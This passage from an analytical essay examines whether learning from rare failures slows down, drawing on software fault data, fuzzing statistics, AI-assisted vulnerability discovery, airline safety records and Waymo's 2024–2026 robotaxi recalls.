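Several of the assumptions do not hold in real repair. For example, engineers may not find the cause of a failure at the first attempt. Bishop and Bloomfield allow for this by multiplying the limit by d, the number of failures before engineers fix a fault. With d = 3, the limit in the example rises to 0.011 failures an hour.

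New faults are harder to allow for. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most failures came from mistakes engineers had made while trying to fix earlier failures. If each repair added half a new fault on average, 100 original faults would lead to 200 in total. A fault introduced at hour 9,000 would also have had only 1,000 hours to cause a failure by hour 10,000, so it can contribute ten times as much to the failure rate as an original fault.

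The derivation also assumes that people keep using the program in the same way. A new feature or a new group of customers can cause a fault that used to appear once in 5,000 years of use to appear every week. Finally, someone has to estimate N, which includes faults that nobody has seen.

Mills and colleagues concluded that developers should rely less on finding faults and more on preventing them, by checking each part of a design with mathematical arguments before running the software. Cobb and Mills report that the software in IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter, which developers wrote partly this way, had millions of users over more than six years with no reported failures.

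### Fuzzing and the discovery of species

A fault's rarity protects users only if the inputs that trigger it arrive by chance. Someone who knows about a fault that normally appears once in 5,000 years of use may be able to trigger it every day, and if it lets them take control of a computer, it is a security vulnerability. Security engineers therefore can't follow Adams's advice to leave rare faults alone.

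One of their main tools is fuzzing, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 1990. As *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) explains, a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs, feeds them to the software under test and checks for crashes and memory errors. Fuzzing resembles driving a fleet of vehicles around at random, except that each test costs almost nothing and a software crash during testing hurts nobody.

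Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, noticed that fuzzing poses the same statistical problem as surveying insects in a rain forest. Each input is like a captured insect, and its species is what the program does with it, such as following a particular path through the code or hitting a particular bug. Ecologists have long estimated how many species their traps have missed, and Böhme applied their methods to software.

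The Good–Turing estimate applies directly to fuzzing. If no input has caused a crash so far, it also serves as an upper limit on the chance that the next one will. Suppose a fuzzer has run 100 million inputs and 50 paths have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input takes a new path is then about one in two million. Google's OSS-Fuzz service was generating some 10 trillion inputs a day at the time, enough for events that rare to happen often. Böhme tested such estimates by fuzzing six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months, and the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

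Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, cites the computer scientist John Rushby for an old objection to any such extrapolation. An engineer can load a bridge at a few critical points and infer how the rest will behave, because physical behaviour changes smoothly, but software can work for one input and fail for a neighbouring one, so a test gives information only about the cases it covers. Böhme replies that the estimates do not assume smoothness. This seems right, but it limits what the estimates can show. They apply to inputs drawn the way the fuzzer draws them, which is not how customers or attackers choose inputs. They also cover only failures that the fuzzer can recognise, which excludes wrong answers that produce no visible error.

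### What one more bug costs

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how discovery grows with effort. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, for a total of more than four years of processor time on 294 open-source programs: 263 from OSS-Fuzz, 25 from a Google test suite in which each program has at least one known vulnerability, and six others. They simulated additional machines by compressing the time scale of the recorded runs, so that an hour of fuzzing counted as half an hour on two machines. This method assumes that machines share their findings instantly and without overhead.

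They found that each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities. For the Google test suite, a straight line relating extra vulnerabilities to doublings explained over 97% of the variation. Finding one more vulnerability in the same time therefore requires multiplying the number of machines by a constant factor, which is the "exponential cost" in the paper's subtitle. Finding the same vulnerabilities again is easier by comparison. With 512 machines, the fuzzer would need less than a minute to expose those that one machine exposed in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

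Böhme and Falk illustrate how much more computing power it takes to find further bugs. Suppose Google's fuzzers, running on 25,000 machines, have stopped finding bugs, and using 100 times as many machines for a month exposes five new critical bugs. After Google fixes those, an attacker using the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more.

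In the earlier model, a geometric tail, not a power law, produced a constant number of discoveries per doubling. Böhme and Falk call their distribution a power law, but their simulation spreads the bugs evenly on a logarithmic scale of frequency, from common to extremely rare. With 1,000 bugs spread over 32 doublings, each doubling of testing exposes about 31. The exponential growth in the testing needed to find each new bug is therefore consistent with a fairly light tail and is not evidence of a heavy one.

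*Software reliability* reports an experiment in which researchers repeatedly ran programs on independently generated inputs. As engineers corrected errors, the logarithm of the failure rate fell almost linearly, so each correction removed about the same fraction of the remaining failure rate, as it would with a geometric tail.

Adams's faults fit less well. Faults in each class of his table appear about a third as often as those in the class before, and a geometric tail would put equal numbers of faults in every class. The number of faults grows 2.5-fold from one class to the next at the frequent end, as it would under a heavy power law, but only 1.2-fold at the rare end. The tail may become lighter there, or many of the rarest faults may not have appeared yet.

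Böhme and Falk's straight lines do not settle the question either, because most of them cover only three to eight doublings. A power law with a tail exponent of 10 would look almost identical over that range, since its discoveries grow by only 7% per doubling. For three of the six programs tested with AFL, discovery was slower than a straight line would predict. In libxml2, the rate of discovery instead rose suddenly. When the researchers let the fuzzer run for three months, they found two straight stretches with different slopes, so a forecast made during the first stretch would have been poor.

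The slope also depends on the tool. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that well-coordinated machines sped up fuzzing by a factor greater than the number of machines, which would weaken the law. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the practitioners who read Böhme and Falk's results before publication, noted that the difficulty of finding a bug is not fixed, and that a fuzzer given the grammar of valid inputs can reach more code with a fraction of the computing power. Well-formed files may often trigger a bug that random bytes would expose once in a trillion attempts.

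### Bug-finding by language models

If a better fuzzer can trigger rare bugs often, a system that reasons about code might do so on a larger scale. Large language models can examine a program, form a hypothesis about where it goes wrong and test it, instead of waiting for a random input to trigger the bug. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a 2022 model, projected that simple random fuzzers would stop finding vulnerabilities within months, while more creative methods would still be finding them ten years later.

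The web browser Firefox is a good test case because its maker, Mozilla, had been fuzzing it for years. *人工智慧揪出Firefox數百漏洞 專家：能力超越人類極限* (林, 2026) reports that Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, confirmed in June 2026 that the AI model Mythos had found hundreds of previously unknown flaws in the browser. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports that the October release fixed 167 security flaws identified with the help of OpenAI's tools. OpenAI itself says its GPT-6 Cyber model identified 81 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*.

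*SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, examined the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, whose entries are called CVE records. The number of records more than doubled in 2026. Among severe bugs whose age is known, those at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. These bugs had survived at least a decade of use, and often testing as well. The survey found the increase consistent with the arrival of language models but could not determine how much of it they caused, because few records name the tool used to find the bug.

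Searching for bugs with AI models also has diminishing returns. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gave each model 12 campaigns and counted the distinct bugs it found as it generated more tokens (word fragments). A Grok model found 18 bugs in the first million tokens per campaign, six in the second million and one in the third. A stronger model, Sol, found 51 in the first million and another 65 in the next two million, or about 41 per doubling of tokens. Three million tokens per campaign is too few to show how Sol's returns would diminish, but the results depend heavily on the model, since Grok had almost stopped finding bugs in a system where Sol found 116.

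The models also still behave partly like samplers, in that two identical searches give different results. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), one model found 127 confirmed vulnerabilities in its first run and 115 in its second. The runs had 82 in common, so together they found 160. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of an animal population. If every bug were equally easy to find, the same method would give a total of about 178, of which both runs missed 18. Some bugs are surely harder to find than others, so the number the model could find is probably higher.

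*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) repeated each scan five times. Of the known vulnerabilities that the models found at least once, 85% appeared in every run. Half of the 161 findings that matched no known vulnerability appeared in only one run. By Good–Turing reasoning, so many one-off findings would suggest that much remains to be discovered, but some of them may be false alarms.

Language models appear to have reduced the problem of diminishing returns in bug-finding without eliminating it. They made it easier to find many bugs that random inputs almost never reach, which shows that a long period of testing without new bugs reflects the limits of the search method as well as the quality of the program. A developer of self-driving cars could face the same problem if its fleet reported few new failures on its usual routes while a different kind of search would expose many. However, the advantage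 of reasoning about code is harder to reproduce on the road, because a program is complete and available to read, while there is no complete list of what might step in front of a car.

Finding bugs faster lowers the risk only if developers also repair them faster, and some changes make finding them less important. Android's developers moved towards programming languages that prevent most memory errors, and *SoK* reports that these errors fell from 76% of the platform's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. A change of language deals with a whole class of faults at once, including those nobody has found. Koopman's arithmetic assumes one repair for each kind of surprise, so it does not account for such a change.

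It is too early to know whether the discoveries of 2026 come from a finite backlog or from a tail that will keep producing them. If it is a backlog, the number of old bugs found each year should fall even as the search continues with better models. This will be hard to see in public counts. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla used to group the memory errors it found internally under a single CVE record and now publishes a separate advisory for each bug. They add that vendors do not have to assign records to such bugs, so a rise or fall in the count may reflect a change in bookkeeping.

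## Airline safety, which kept improving as accidents grew rarer

Commercial aviation looks like the strongest counterexample to the argument that learning slows down. Most airline pilots never experience a fatal accident, so the industry has few to learn from. Yet a passenger's risk of dying has roughly halved every ten years since the late 1960s.

### Fifty years of falling risk

The best-known figures come from a 2024 paper by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), summarised in MIT News' *Study*. Barnett and Reig Torra divide the number of passengers killed in accidents or deliberate attacks by the number who boarded.

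Barnett had long preferred a different measure, the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would not survive it. Barnett (2019), in *Airline Safety*, explains that he changed measures because the older one overstated the risk to a typical passenger. Planes with fatalities in 2008–17 carried an average of 62 passengers, compared with 102 for all flights. He also rejects deaths per mile, because a flight's length has almost nothing to do with its danger.

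The table shows their figures next to a rough count of the industry's experience. The flight totals are estimates based on the yearly counts in Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) and the running totals in Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026).

| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Fall in risk per year since the previous period | Total jet flights by mid-period | Fall in risk per doubling of flights |
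|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | | 37 million | |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 7% | 130 million | 35% |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 5% | 250 million | 45% |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 7% | 430 million | 60% |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 10% | 680 million | 80% |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 7% | 900 million | 75% |

Gallagher's *Steady Improvement* (2024) quotes the paper's conclusion that "the annual percentage rate of decline did not fall". The risk was already down to 1 in 11.1 million in the 26 months before the pandemic, so the pandemic does not explain the last row.

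The gains did shrink in absolute terms. The first step in the table saved about 1.5 lives per million boardings, and the last saved about 0.05. At today's five billion boardings a year, that last step still saves about 270 lives annually.

### Gains per doubling of flights

The percentage gain in airline safety per doubling of total flights grew over time. Under Wright's law, it would have stayed constant, and yearly progress would have slowed sharply because total flights doubled about every six years in the 1970s but took about 18 years to double by the 2010s. If risk had kept falling by 35% per doubling after 1978–87, it would have been about 1 in 2.6 million in 2018–22, five times the actual figure.

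Boeing's accident counts show the same pattern. Fatal accidents per departure fell by 60% between 2006–15 and 2016–25, while total departures grew by only about half a doubling.

The early percentages are the least certain because the totals leave out propeller planes and Soviet-built jets, which understates how much experience airlines had by 1973. Adding 100 million earlier flights raises the first percentage from 35% to about 65%. The last two stay near 80%, so the gain per doubling still does not appear to shrink.

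Risk has therefore tracked the passage of time more closely than the number of flights, which suggests that much of the improvement came from something other than accumulated flying. New aircraft are an obvious possible cause. Airbus sorts jets into four generations and reports ten-year average rates of fatal accidents for each. The rate is 0.14 per million flights for the third generation, which introduced electronic cockpit displays, and 0.04 for the fourth, whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits. By 2025 the fourth generation made 59% of all flights.

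That comparison probably overstates the technology's effect. Airbus built the planes that make most fourth-generation flights, and newer aircraft may go first to airlines that already have better training and maintenance. Crew training and regulation also changed over the same decades. No simple calculation separates these causes, and MIT News notes in an earlier article that Barnett does not explain what caused the trend. New designs also incorporate lessons from old crashes, so some of the apparent benefit of better technology comes from experience.

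Differences between countries show that published lessons are not enough. Barnett and Reig Torra divide countries into three tiers by airline safety record. In 2018–22, the death risk per boarding was about 1 in 80 million in each of the top two tiers. The risk in the third tier was 36.5 times that in the first, even though third-tier airlines can read the same accident reports. Barnett compares the third tier's present risk to that of the safest countries 40 or 50 years ago.

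### The record in 2025 and 2026

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight of them killed 394 people on board, about twice the five-year average of 198. The crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in Ahmedabad in June caused 241 of those deaths. Airlines carried more than five billion passengers that year, so there was about one death per 13 million passengers, roughly the 2018–22 level.

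Other counts of the year's fatal accidents range from three to twelve. Airbus counts three because it leaves out the Air India crash until investigators determine the cause. The UN's aviation agency reported four, according to Human Progress's *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025*. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) lists twelve because it includes smaller aircraft.

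There is some evidence that progress has stalled. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) tracks fatality risk, which counts a crash with no survivors as one and a crash that kills half the people on board as a half. The five-year average fell from 0.21 per million flights in 2016 to 0.12 in 2019, and was still 0.12 in 2025. If it had fallen 7% a year after 2019, it would have reached about 0.08 by 2025.

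But the 2021–25 average rests on the equivalent of about 21 crashes without survivors, so chance alone could easily move it by a fifth. With so few crashes, it takes about a decade to distinguish a steady 7% annual improvement clearly from no improvement. IATA's simpler measure, the rate of fatal accidents, did keep improving, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25, or about 5% a year.

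The safest countries are even harder to judge. Of the 153 passengers who died in the top two tiers in 2018–22, 123 were on one China Eastern flight. Without that crash, the risk of death in those tiers would have been about 1 in 400 million instead of 1 in 80 million.

Figures for 2026 are incomplete. Angel (2026), in *More fatal aviation accidents in 2026 but fewer deaths*, lists 49 deaths up to mid-June, nearly all in small aircraft and helicopters. The one airliner on the list is an Air Canada regional jet that hit a fire truck while landing at New York's LaGuardia airport in March, killing both pilots. The list omits a January crash in northern Colombia, recorded in Wikipedia's *2026 in aviation*, that killed all 15 people on board.

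### Learning from samples of one

The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) acknowledges that airlines have fewer accidents to learn from as they get better at preventing them. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, write that organisations can get around this problem by studying each event in much more detail and by treating events that nearly happened, or that they only imagine, as experience.

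Accident investigation is one reason airline safety kept improving as accidents grew rarer. The Chicago Convention, an international treaty, obliges states to investigate accidents. Investigators look for every condition that contributed, including training, maintenance, cockpit design and the wording of procedures, so one crash can produce a dozen recommendations.

Pilots and controllers file confidential reports about near misses. Airlines also download data from ordinary flights and search them for warning signs, such as planes that come in too fast or too steeply but land safely. When a danger is clear, regulators can order every operator of an aircraft type to act. After an engine separated from a UPS MD-11 cargo plane during take-off from Louisville in November 2025, the US regulator grounded the type within days.

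On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The controller had cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this as permission to descend at once to an altitude that was safe only closer to the airport. Pilots and controllers had different ideas about who was responsible for keeping the plane clear of the hills.

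About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. The crew reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The regulator then clarified what an approach clearance permits and required large airliners to carry a device that sounds an alarm when the plane is too close to the ground. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports from all airlines, so that a warning like United's would reach everyone.

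The first terrain alarms measured only the distance straight down, which gave crews little time if steep ground lay ahead. In 1995 an American Airlines jet with a working alarm hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, and 159 people died. Regulators then required a device that compares the plane's position with a stored map of the terrain, and US airliners had to have it by 2005. Airbus credits this device and improved navigation displays with cutting the rate of fatal crashes into terrain by 87% between the second and third generations of jets.

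The complete fix took three decades, but it covers far more than the mistake at Dulles. The alarm sounds whether the crew misunderstood a clearance, misread a chart or entered the wrong waypoint. Like Android's move to safer programming languages, it deals with a whole class of failures, as do the systems that warn pilots of other aircraft.

This may be the main reason so much could be learned from a small number of accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan's *Learning From Complexity* (2002) provides some statistical support. They studied the accidents and less serious incidents of US airlines from 1983 to 1997, measuring each airline's learning by how much its rate of these events later fell, controlling for other influences. Airlines whose past errors had varied causes generally improved more than those whose errors had similar causes.

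The finding suggests that varied errors push an airline to look for deeper weaknesses. If each lesson covered only its own cause, varied errors should have helped least, because a repeated cause is the most likely to return. The finding may not hold for every airline. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild, 2000), an earlier version of the study, found the effect only among specialist airlines. Generalists learned from other airlines' experience and from improvements in technology.

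### When warnings go unused

Near misses supply more data than crashes, but they are easy to misread. March and colleagues point out that a pilot avoiding a collision is evidence both that the danger is real and that the system can cope with it.

In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. US investigators later counted more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner there had come within a nautical mile of each other and less than 400 feet apart in height. The Flight Safety Foundation blames, among other things, a failure to act on warning signals in time. More flights would have added to the warnings that nobody had acted on.

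Minor accidents can also mislead because the common types often differ from the deadly ones. Boeing counts 306 jet accidents in 2016–25, 31 of them fatal. The most frequent types IATA recorded in 2025 included tail strikes, in which the rear of the plane scrapes the runway, and damage on the ground. An airline could eliminate both and still do little to prevent loss of control in flight, a leading cause of deaths.

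The industry's method depends on accident reports, but many are unfinished. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of the reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023, ranging from 81% in the former Soviet states to 19% in Africa. The Flight Safety Foundation counted final reports for 58% of airliner accidents from 2020 to 2024, but for only 41% of the fatal ones.

### What a robot fleet could copy

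A company with 10,000 household robots could copy much of this and do some of it better. Each robot can record its camera footage and its software's decisions before a failure, so investigators don't have to reconstruct the reasoning behind them, as they do when a flight crew dies. The company can automatically log every near miss, such as a robot almost knocking a pan off a stove. It can also send a fix to the whole fleet overnight, whereas airlines took years to install terrain alarms.

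Sharing lessons between companies would be harder. United's unshared warning in 1974 shows the danger of keeping lessons private, but competing robot makers have little reason to publish their failures unless a regulator requires it. Some of the necessary oversight already exists for robotaxis, whose accidents US federal agencies can investigate.

Aviation has learned to handle rare situations, but it has also reduced how many of them planes encounter. Controllers separate aircraft, runways have standard markings, and crews follow published routes. The analogy is weaker for a household robot, which may have to carry boiling water across a kitchen with toddlers and dogs in it.

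Pilots then deal with many of the surprises that remain. Barnett told Bloomberg, as quoted by MIT News, that when something alarming happens, the pilots generally "know what to do and bring the plane back safely". The accident rate measures the risk left after two trained people have used their judgment, so it could keep falling even if the aircraft's own systems met as many unfamiliar situations as before. A robot working alone has to supply that judgment itself or call a person for help, although, unlike an airliner, it can usually stop.

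Aviation also changes slowly. The MD-11 that crashed in Louisville was 34 years old, and a lesson about an aircraft type can stay useful for as long as the type flies. A robot maker that replaces its software every month cannot assume that last year's safe operating hours apply to this month's version. Fixes can also cause new failures, as earlier repairs did in many of the cases Adams studied at IBM. When a robot maker sends out a faulty fix overnight, it reaches every robot at once.

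Even in aviation, the list of hazards keeps growing. The Flight Safety Foundation recorded 101 incidents of overheating lithium batteries on passenger aircraft in 2025, up from an average of 58 a year in 2020–24. IATA reports that incidents of false GPS signals rose 193% between 2023 and 2025.

Airlines learned from fatal accidents, and that is the hardest part of their experience to copy. Boeing counts 645 fatal jet accidents since 1959, with more than 30,000 deaths on board. The makers of robots that carry boiling water or drive cars cannot expect the public to tolerate first decades as deadly as those of the jet age.

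## Waymo's growth from hundreds to thousands of cars

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has come closer than anyone else in the United States to an experimental test of the slowdown argument. Within about two years, its fleet grew so much that it went from seldom encountering rare events to encountering them every week, and the company has to report safety defects to a federal regulator.

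*Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a New York Times report carried by The Star in August 2026, puts the fleet at about 700 cars in early 2025 and nearly 4,000 by that month, in 15 metropolitan areas. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 for late November. The growth looks less steep in Waymo's recall filings, which count every car capable of driving itself. By that count, Waymo had 1,212 cars in November 2024, so the fleet has grown a little under fourfold since then.

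Waymo's total driverless mileage also grew quickly. It rose from 127 million miles in September 2025 to 170 million in December, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, and reached at least 271 million by the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) put the pace in October at about 50 million miles a quarter, which implies a total of roughly 350 million by late November. The total doubled in the eight months to May 2026. At 50 million miles a quarter, doubling it again would take about 15 months, so Waymo has to keep adding cars to keep doubling its total every eight months.

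Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave a record 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, but its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. An empty car can still encounter something new, as one did in Texas.

### Failures along the way

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left nearly 1,600 Waymos frozen for at least two minutes. Power cuts are familiar to city drivers, but this one affected a large part of the fleet at once. Waymo relies on remote assistants, staff who advise or direct a driverless car when it requests help. If 1,600 cars each need one minute of an assistant's time over the course of a week, that is about 27 hours of work. If all the requests arrive at once, a team of 50 needs 32 minutes to clear them, and the cars at the back of the queue may be blocking a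 street.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to the company's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The fallback that Koopman recommended in 2018 therefore needs a safe response to a surprise as well as a way to detect it. Waymo restricted where and when its cars could run that same day, and it temporarily suspended service in the city, TTNews reports.

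Waymo's longest series of problems occurred on freeways. It began public freeway rides in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the zone, or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

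A passenger named Elliot Slade told the New York Times about a ride that month in which the car accelerated to highway speed in a closed lane and wove past a truck and workers. Slade pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the freeway.

Waymo updated its software in June and began returning to freeways on the 25th. Its cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another car tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Starting 11 November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company then restricted freeway driving in its other markets, and at the end of the month it was still working on a fix.

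The July 4 fireworks in San Francisco were different because everyone knew the date in advance. Waymo sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, limited where people could hail cars, and had a team ready to take manual control of stuck vehicles. Its cars still began stalling more than two hours before the show. They blocked intersections, and some drivers waited behind them for over three hours. Several Waymos ran out of battery where tow trucks could not reach them, and at least two drove over exploding fireworks.

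Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Times that such crowds are part of a normal weekend in a big city, so they are edge cases only for the cars. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, made the same complaint about emergency scenes in a July letter to developers.

### Eight recalls

Waymo owns all its cars, so in a recall it describes the defect to NHTSA and then changes the software, the maps or the places where the cars may drive, usually without sending the cars back to a garage. It had filed eight recalls by the end of November 2026.

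| Recall filed | Cars | Total driverless miles by then | Failure | First known event | New kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | 10 million | Hit a pickup on tow at an odd angle | December 2023 | Yes |
| June 2024 | 672 | 20 million | Hit a utility pole in an alley | May 2024 | Yes |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | 80 million | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | December 2022 | Yes |
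| December 2025 | 3,067 | 160 million | Drove on past stopped school buses | September 2025 | Yes |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | 240 million | Drove into a flooded road | April 2026 | Yes |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | 260 million | Entered freeway construction zones | April 2026 | Yes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | 350 million | Entered closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | No |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | 350 million | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | By November 2026 | Yes |

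The mileages are estimates, and those before September 2025 are the roughest.

The two oldest recalls look most like the textbook long tail. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a tow truck in Phoenix pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. The Waymo behind misjudged where the pickup would go and touched it. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide for the pole to be dangerous: it stood inside the road without a hard edge on the map, the software rated it as unlikely to cause damage, it lay in the car's path, and nothing else nearby was prompting the car to steer clear.

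### New kinds per doubling

The fleet's last five doublings in total mileage took it from about 11 million miles to 350 million. Six new kinds of failure led to recalls during that growth. The next table compares how these six were spread across the doublings with the spread the earlier model predicts for each type of tail.

| Total miles (millions) | 11–22 | 22–44 | 44–88 | 88–175 | 175–350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
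| New kinds recalled | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Geometric tail | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Power law, a = 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Power law, a = 1.25 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| New kinds without freeways and San Antonio | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The count rises, as it would under a heavy tail, with no sign of a short list running out. But six cases are too few to settle much. If each case were equally likely to occur in any doubling, the last doubling would still get three or more about one time in ten. The last row is a bigger problem for the heavy-tail reading, because the rise disappears if we leave out the failures on a new road type and in one of Waymo's newer cities.

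The result also depends on how one sorts the failures. One could fairly treat the pole, the chains and the gates as one kind, since all are stationary objects that the car should have avoided. The Good–Turing estimate is even more sensitive to what one counts. Six kinds of failure have appeared exactly once in eight recalls, which gives a 75% chance that the next recall will be for something new. If one counts incidents instead, leaving the hand signals aside, there are more than 50, and only the pole and the flood have appeared only once each, so the estimate falls below 4%.

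Recalls are an uneven record of discovery. Waymo took four days to decide on a recall after a single incident on a flooded road. For collisions with chains and gates, it took 29 months from the first collision cited in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). During that time, there were 15 more collisions and NHTSA opened an investigation. If Waymo had been as quick to issue recalls in 2022 as it was in 2026, the early doublings might include more of them. The count also excludes the power cut and the July 4 gridlock because neither led to its own recall.

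The software also keeps changing. The school-bus failure first appeared with a release from August 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), so it came from a change Waymo made rather than a rare event the fleet had finally encountered.

### Where new failures come from

Some failures appear simply because the fleet drives more miles in the same conditions. At 50 million miles a quarter, a once-in-a-million-miles event happens about four times a week. With 100 cars, it would happen about once every ten weeks. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* quotes Koopman telling Business Insider that with a hundred cars "you can't ignore it anymore". The pickup and the pole fit this explanation. If it is right, new failures will keep turning up on streets the fleet has driven for years, at a slowly falling rate per mile.

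New cities and road types change the mix of situations the cars encounter. Even a fleet that had handled nearly every situation on San Francisco's streets would be inexperienced on a freeway with a lane closed for roadworks. If this explanation is right, each expansion should bring a burst of failures, followed by a decline if the fixes work. The freeway failures did begin within months of the first public rides, but they returned in October instead of continuing to decline.

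The edge of the area where Waymo's cars are allowed to drive can also be a hazard. In October 2025, before Waymo had opened freeways to all its cars, a routing error sent a car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101. It stopped in the right lane just past the entrance ramp. An SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. A rider in Miami described a car that reached the limit of its area on a freeway ramp and sat there for 45 minutes. As a quick remedy for floods and closed lanes, Waymo has restricted where its cars go. This lowers the risk immediately, but it adds more boundaries and stops the fleet from gaining experience beyond them.

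Other events affect many cars at once. The power cut and the fireworks are the clearest examples, and the seven cars of 18 May are possibly another, since they shared the same software and met construction on the same day. In Wuhan in April 2026, the Chinese service Apollo Go appeared to shut down suddenly, leaving robotaxis stopped across the city, some of them on freeways. Having more cars on the road makes such an event worse, but the company learns little more from it, because when 1,600 cars freeze in one power cut, it has 1,600 recordings of the same event.

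Waymo could separate these explanations with its own logs if it analyzed old and new streets separately, timed the failures in each new area from the day it arrived there, and counted an event that affected several cars only once. Even without that analysis, the recalls suggest that expansion accounts for many of the problems that surfaced in 2026, since three of that year's four recalls involved freeways or San Antonio.

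### Fewer injuries per mile, more incidents in total

Waymo's crash record over the same period is very good. The company compares its crashes with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities. Over 271 million miles in five cities up to June 2026, it counted 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths and 82% fewer with any injury, according to CarScoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*. Waymo had about 185 injury crashes, 841 fewer than the roughly 1,025 estimated for human drivers. Such comparisons have to account for under-reporting, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, while Waymo must report even minor crashes. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer for Waymo,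 according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Injury crashes are nevertheless a poor measure of whether Waymo is still learning. The reduction in injury crashes was already 82% at the end of 2025, and it stayed there while total mileage grew by 60%. Other drivers cause most of the remaining crashes. Understanding AI's reporters reviewed 78 crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag, and in 60 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind or while it was stopped. Better handling of floods or hand signals would hardly change the injury crash rate.

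The number of strange incidents can grow even when the rate of harm per mile is low, because total incidents are the rate multiplied by the miles. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its crashes per mile fell. New kinds of failure also became rarer per mile. Waymo recalled its cars for three in its first 80 million miles, about one per 27 million, and for four in the next 270 million, about one per 68 million. Yet the yearly count rose from two in both 2024 and 2025 to three in 2026.

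New kinds of events per mile fell, new kinds per doubling rose, and the injury rate relative to human drivers stayed level. Someone could quote any one of these as proof that the fleet's learning is going well or badly.

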